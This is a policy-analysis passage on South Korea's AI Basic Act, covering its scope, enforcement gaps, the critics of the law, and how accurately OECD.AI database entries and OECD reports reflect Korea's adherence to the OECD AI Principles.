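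A bank that builds its own loan-screening system might escape the duties entirely. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer who spoke at the same seminar as Jung, said such a bank could claim that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants that AI assessed them. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say it was correct. MSIT's guidelines give it some support, because they exclude firms that use AI internally to develop their own products or services.

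This is the Act's most serious departure from the Recommendation, under which the bank and the employer would both be AI actors. Korea's guidelines advise companies to consider affected people and collect their opinions every few months, but Park finds no basis for this in the statute. Park also argues that a court could reject the ministry's reading, since guidelines do not bind judges. Companies have good reason to follow that reading until a court rejects it.

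MSIT's guidelines also narrow the range of high-impact AI by largely excluding systems that keep a person involved in the decision, though they still cover some loan reviews that AI significantly affects. The ministry has acknowledged that little apart from highly automated cars currently qualifies. But the decree exempts self-driving cars, among other products, from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. The Act's strongest rules on oversight, explanation and records therefore apply to very little for now.

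Companies that break the rules may face an order to correct or stop what they are doing, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000), which is small for a large developer. MSIT also announced a one-year grace period, during which it would investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. If the ministry kept to this, an ordinary breach could not have led to a fine by December 2026. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (Shim, 2026) presents this emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, but it relies on the view of Amazon's cloud business, which has an interest in light enforcement.

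### Testing the gaps against the OECD text

The Act does not give people a way to challenge an AI system's output. One of the 2024 bills, by the Assembly member Hwang Hee, would have let users of high-risk AI demand an explanation, object to a result or refuse it. Jung also criticised the final law for saying too little about redress and compensation. The OECD text is less demanding than Hwang's bill, since it calls for giving people the information they need to challenge an output but not for a complaints procedure. Korea could therefore meet it through a duty to explain, but the explanation would have to be owed to the rejected loan applicant, and under MSIT's guidelines it may be owed only to the bank.

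Other laws fill part of this gap. Yang (2025) points out in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights of consent and information over AI. But that article applies to fully automated decisions, so it may not help a loan applicant if a bank employee looked at the AI's score before refusing the loan.

The Act also excludes defence and national security, for which the Recommendation makes no exception. The civil society groups had wanted military and intelligence uses on the list of high-risk AI. The National AI Strategy Committee decided on 6 November to give priority to considering a separate law for these fields, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim, 2026). Such a law would be compatible with the Recommendation, but the plan to consider one does not yet provide any protection.

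Korea's Act bans no uses of AI, while the EU bans some outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of facial recognition. This difference does not affect Korea's adherence to the OECD principles, which do not call for any bans. Bans may still be good policy, and Jinbonet and its partners argued that they are easier to introduce before companies have invested in a technology.

### Too weak or too broad?

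Jinbonet continued to criticize the Act after it passed. With the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network, it listed the main points in dispute: the lack of bans, the narrow scope of high-impact AI, weak penalties, and poor rights and remedies for affected people. APC and Jinbonet (2025) also described the Act as focused on industrial development. In their earlier statement, Jinbonet and its partners had called for an independent regulator because they thought MSIT was too committed to promoting the industry.

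The groups reported in 2024 that the ministry had answered that AI was still at an early stage and needed as little regulation as possible, and that penalties would require a social consensus. The groups replied that AI was already harming people, and cited a worker crushed to death in 2023 by an industrial robot that had misidentified the person as a box. The ministry's caution about regulation is reasonable where the harms are speculative, but much less convincing for hiring and lending, where the Assembly has already decided that AI can seriously affect people's rights.

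The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has the opposite complaint. Its report *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) asks the Assembly to narrow the definition of an AI system to those that create new governance problems. The report's Korean edition praises the measures to promote industry but argues that the computing threshold, the labels and the reporting duties will create more paperwork than accountability. The paperwork concern is plausible, particularly for small firms. But a narrower definition would take Korea further from the OECD's, which is deliberately broad. A law can define AI broadly and still reserve its heavier duties for risky systems, as the AI Basic Act does.

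The government has answered critics on this side that the Act contains only the minimum necessary regulation, and the narrow guidelines and grace period support this claim. In Item 34 of the AI Action Plan, it also accepts that the regulatory provisions lack clarity, fairness, enforceability and international consistency. The item instructs MSIT to change the person the Act protects from the "user" to the "affected person", and to divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and the organisations that use AI. Park is not a neutral source here, having served on the committee behind the plan and led the drafting of a prototype for this item. Still, both changes would bring the Act closer to the OECD text.

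MSIT has set up a task force to prepare the amendments. Under rules it adopted on 6 November, the committee prefers amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws to writing new ones, partly because Assembly members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. It wants clearer standards for companies rather than more duties, but promises quick legislation if misuse of AI threatens lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. Ten days later, Kang was still asking for a clearer definition of "operator". Jung wanted better redress too, but urged the government to assess the social and economic effects of any new rules before legislating.

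## Reporting to the OECD, and what the reports show

Korea has no formal duty to report to the OECD, but principle 2.5 asks governments to gather evidence of their progress. The OECD collects some of that evidence by surveying national officials. It adds their answers to the OECD.AI database, then uses them in its reports on how countries are implementing the principles. Much of what the OECD has published about Korea's adherence is therefore based on Korean officials' descriptions of their own country's policies.

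### How the survey works

The OECD has invited officials known as national contact points to report their countries' AI policies twice a year since 2020, according to its 2024 report to its Council. Each country can appoint one or more. The OECD's *Guidance to National Contact Points*, last updated in February 2023, dates the first data collection to 2019, shortly before OECD.AI opened to the public.

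Contact points answer three main questions: which bodies co-ordinate AI policy, which initiatives carry out the five policy recommendations, and which initiatives deal with ethical problems such as unfairness or a lack of transparency. For each initiative, they should also state which OECD principles it addresses, whether anyone has evaluated it, and what it costs. They then choose at least one of 25 "policy instruments", such as a national strategy, a research grant or a new regulation. The OECD groups these instruments under governance, financial support, "enablers" such as data and computing power, and guidance and regulation.

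The survey is a good record of what a government has launched but a poor guide to what it has neglected, because none of the questions in the guidance is about principles on which a country has done little. Contact points who cannot answer a mandatory question may leave it blank and tell the OECD. OECD analysts also add and edit entries, and the current version of the database, the Policy Navigator, shows who added each entry and who last changed it.

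### Three Korean entries

The entries for Korea's 2019 strategy, its 2020 ethics standards and the AI Basic Act differ in who wrote them and how much information they contain.

| | 2019 strategy | 2020 ethics standards (older entry) | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by | Korea's contact point, 9 July 2025 | Not stated; last updated 9 September 2022 | OECD analyst, 1 July 2026 |
| Filed as | National strategy | National strategies, agendas and plans | Other initiatives, programmes and projects |
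| Status | Complete, 2020 to 2022 | No end date | Active, from 2026 |
| Evaluated | Yes, but results not public | No | Not stated |
| Budget | Not available | Not applicable | Not stated |

The OECD's *National Strategy for AI* (2025), the entry for the 2019 strategy, lists the strategy as complete in 2022, but the stated objectives include the digital competitiveness target for 2030. Ministries may have finished their tasks by 2022, but it was too early to know whether the strategy had worked. The entry records an evaluation, which could have shown which tasks they finished, but it does not name the evaluator, and the results are not public. The budget field is also unhelpful, even though the strategy itself contains spending figures.

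The entry's 2025 date probably reflects a batch update or a move to the new version of the site, rather than a delay of more than five years in reporting the strategy. Korea already had entries in the database by 2022, and its contact point added at least two others on the same day in July 2025, the OECD's *Implementation Plan for Nationwide Diffusion of AI into Everyday Life* (2025) and *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The second title resembles that of the trustworthy-AI strategy of May 2021, but the entry appears to describe a later plan, because its start year is 2023 and its summary mentions ChatGPT.

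The OECD's older entry for the ethics standards omits inclusive growth from its list of principles but gives inclusiveness as the societal challenge the standards emphasise. Whoever completed the form seems to have treated the list of principles as a formality. The answer "No" on evaluation is more informative and is consistent with the lack of published evidence that companies used the standards.

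An OECD analyst wrote the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the entry for Korea's most important AI measure. It appeared 18 months after the National Assembly passed the Act and more than five months after the Act took effect. Eight weeks before this entry appeared, Korea's own contact point had added the OECD's *AI Hub* (2026), an entry for a data platform that has operated since 2017.

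The analyst's summary covers the Act's passage and main parts, but it is unreliable on details. It calls Korea the second country to enact such a law but names two predecessors, one of which was a US executive order, not a law. It uses "high-risk" where the Act has "high-impact", and it omits the fines, the grace period and the amendment of December 2025. The filing is a bigger problem for anyone searching the database, because a reader looking for binding regulation could easily miss a statute filed under "other" programmes and projects.

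Entries that are missing altogether are harder to identify. On 28 November 2026, the OECD's *AI initiatives from Korea* began with five initiatives. Three days later, the OECD's newer page for the 2020 ethics standards displayed ten other Korean entries, four of which were also among those five. Neither list included an earlier entry for the Act, the AI Action Plan of February 2026 or the 2026 ethics principles, which the government announced on 24 August, according to The Korea Times. Both lists were partial, so any of these could be elsewhere in the database. If the ethics principles are absent, the delay is still short for a twice-yearly survey. The Action Plan would be a more serious omission.

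Other countries' entries have similar faults. A paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI compared OECD.AI with governments' own websites in August 2022. Its *Executive Summary* reports that some information was wrong or out of date, and that about 30 of the 814 entries were blank. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 initiatives, but the author found only four evaluations. In 27 cases the entry had no link to an evaluation. OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and might be too recent to evaluate. That was a fair answer in 2022, but it does not explain why the results for Korea's strategy, which supposedly ended that year, were still not public in 2025.

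### Why the counts mislead

Kim Sook-kyoung, a visiting professor at the Korean science and technology university KAIST, used OECD.AI data from December 2024 to compare how active 69 countries' governments were in AI policy. *글로벌 AI 정책의 흐름과 비교* reports 51 policy instruments for Korea, compared with 124 for the United States, 93 for the United Kingdom, 41 for Japan and 38 for Singapore.

Most of Korea's instruments were split fairly evenly among enablers (29.4%), financial support (29.4%) and governance (27.5%). Guidance and regulation made up only 13.7% (about seven instruments), compared with 32.3% (about 40) in the United States and 18.9% across the whole database. Kim Sook-kyoung concludes that Korea has put less weight on regulation and trust than on industry, and warns that the imbalance could hold back its ambition to lead in AI.

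The conclusion is plausible, given how much of Korea's strategy concerned chips, data and start-ups, but the numbers are weak support for it. The older entry for the 2020 ethics standards classes them only under national strategies, an instrument type in the governance group. Unless someone had changed this by December 2024, Korea's main ethics text did not count as guidance. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in the last week of that month. The Act imposed duties across the whole economy, but counting it as one regulatory instrument would have raised Korea's share only from 13.7% to about 15.4%. The United States had about 30 instruments classed as new AI regulation at the time, but no general AI law.

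One policy initiative can involve several instruments, and according to the OECD's guidance most probably do. A contact point who ticks more boxes can therefore make a country look more active in a count of instruments. The OECD reported 1,020 initiatives in January 2024, while Kim counted 1,883 instruments 11 months later, and new policies alone can't easily explain a gap that large. Duplicate entries also inflate the counts. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, another part of the CIGI paper, gives the example of Australia's AI scholarships for doctoral students, which appeared twice.

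OECD staff told CIGI that some contact points report everything their governments do, while others report less. The difference between Korea's 51 instruments and Japan's 41 may therefore reflect how diligently each contact point reports as much as it reflects policy. More importantly, as Kim Sook-kyoung acknowledges, the data cover policy announcements but do not directly capture whether governments carried out the policies or what they achieved. The counts are useful for finding policies to investigate, but they cannot measure adherence.

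### Korea in the OECD's implementation reports

The OECD has published two general reports based on the database and sent a third to its Council. *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021) covers only the five policy recommendations. It draws on the database and on 24 case studies that officials and other experts presented at online meetings. In January 2021 Deuk Jung Kim, of Korea's National IT Industry Promotion Agency, presented Korea's AI policy to the group. Korean projects, including the AI Hub and the "Data Dam", a scheme for collecting and sharing training data, feature in four of the report's 23 figures, which shows that the OECD found them instructive. However, the report was meant to identify good practices and did not test whether each government had kept its promises.

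The OECD's second report, published in 2023, used initiatives that governments had reported by May of that year. It extended coverage to all ten principles, again with examples from different countries.

The 2024 report to the Council carries more weight because the Council had asked for it when adopting the Recommendation. The OECD states there that Korea incorporated the principles into its national strategy, its ethics standards and its strategy for trustworthy AI. One passage says that Korea "reported" drawing on the principles for its strategy, but the executive summary calls them "foundational pillars" of Korea's strategy and governance without attributing the claim to anyone.

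Korea's own documents show that it clearly used the Recommendation, but calling it "foundational" overstates its role. The strategy gave no ministry the job of following up on the Recommendation, and the ethics standards left out the ability to challenge an AI system's result.

The report concludes that the evidence indicates progress by Adherents on each of the ten principles. It assesses them as a group, and the OECD does not grade individual countries. The report's examples are more informative about Korea. They include Korea under eight principles, citing its ethics forum, its self-assessment checklist and a set of school textbooks on AI ethics, among others, but not under transparency (1.3) or robustness, security and safety (1.4). The report predates the AI Basic Act, which has provisions on both, and its examples are not a full survey. Still, the lack of a Korean example on transparency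 matches the main weakness of the 2020 standards.

The OECD supplemented the database with a questionnaire, which it sent to government delegates in December 2023. Seventeen respondents, out of 46 Adherents, answered a question about the opportunities of generative AI, and only seven answered one about its risks. The report nevertheless says that "most Adherents" saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. For the separate questions about implementation, the report attributes the answers to "most", "several" or "some" Adherents without giving numbers.

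The report does not state whether Korea replied, but its account of how Korea used the principles probably comes from the questionnaire. Some governments that replied asked for better monitoring of implementation, including benchmarks. They also said the values were hard to turn into practical measures, a difficulty Korea had tried to address with its checklists.

### A closer look at Korea's public sector

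The OECD examined Korea more closely in its Digital Government Review, written before the AI Basic Act took effect. The review's AI chapter, *Leveraging AI for government transformation*, covers only the government's own use of AI. That use is a direct test of adherence because public bodies are also AI actors.

Korea ranked first of 33 countries in the OECD's 2023 index of how well prepared central governments are to use AI, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. Countries earn points for strategies, public consultation, oversight bodies and transparency tools, as well as for actual use. Of 13 Korean public institutions that the OECD surveyed, eight used AI in their internal operations and eight used it for services and policy-making. None reported using it to prevent fraud or strengthen internal controls, though the reviewers found a procurement tool elsewhere in government that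 detects anomalies.

The reviewers were more critical of the safeguards. They noted that several of Korea's policies on the safe use of AI in government were non-binding, and called for stronger ethical oversight and more transparency. Most specifically, they criticized Korea for having no complete, current and public register of the AI systems its government uses. The AI Hub includes some examples, but agencies do not have to add theirs. The United States requires agencies to update an inventory at least once a year, and the Netherlands has a voluntary public register.

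A register would help with transparency and accountability. For instance, people who suspect that AI influenced a decision about their benefits could check whether the agency uses such a system and who is responsible for it. Without a register, they depend on the agency to tell them. Korea can score highly despite this gap because a government can be well prepared to use AI and still disclose little about where it does so.

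The review is better evidence than the database entries, since OECD staff visited Seoul and Sejong in 2024 and reached their own conclusions. But it relies heavily on surveys that Korean institutions completed, and it contains at least one important error about the AI Basic Act. According to the review, the Act requires developers and operators to assess the effects of high-risk AI on fundamental rights, but under Article 35, companies must only endeavour to do so. For that passage, the review cites the websites of two compliance firms rather than the Act.

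Civil society groups have described problems that the OECD's reviewers did not. APC and Jinbonet reported in 2025 that public institutions had introduced AI recruitment systems without properly assessing their risks or performance. They also said one government project had given facial recognition data to AI developers without the consent of the people concerned. Both groups campaign for stricter rules, so their choice of cases is not neutral, but their claims are specific and an official register could help others check them. The groups also called for more research into which AI systems Korean institutions were adopting.

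The government may already be collecting much of this information. According to the OECD's review, the National Intelligence Service began a survey in 2025 of AI projects in ministries, large local governments and public institutions, covering 2023 to 2027. Its purpose is to update security guidelines, and the review mentions no plan to publish the results.
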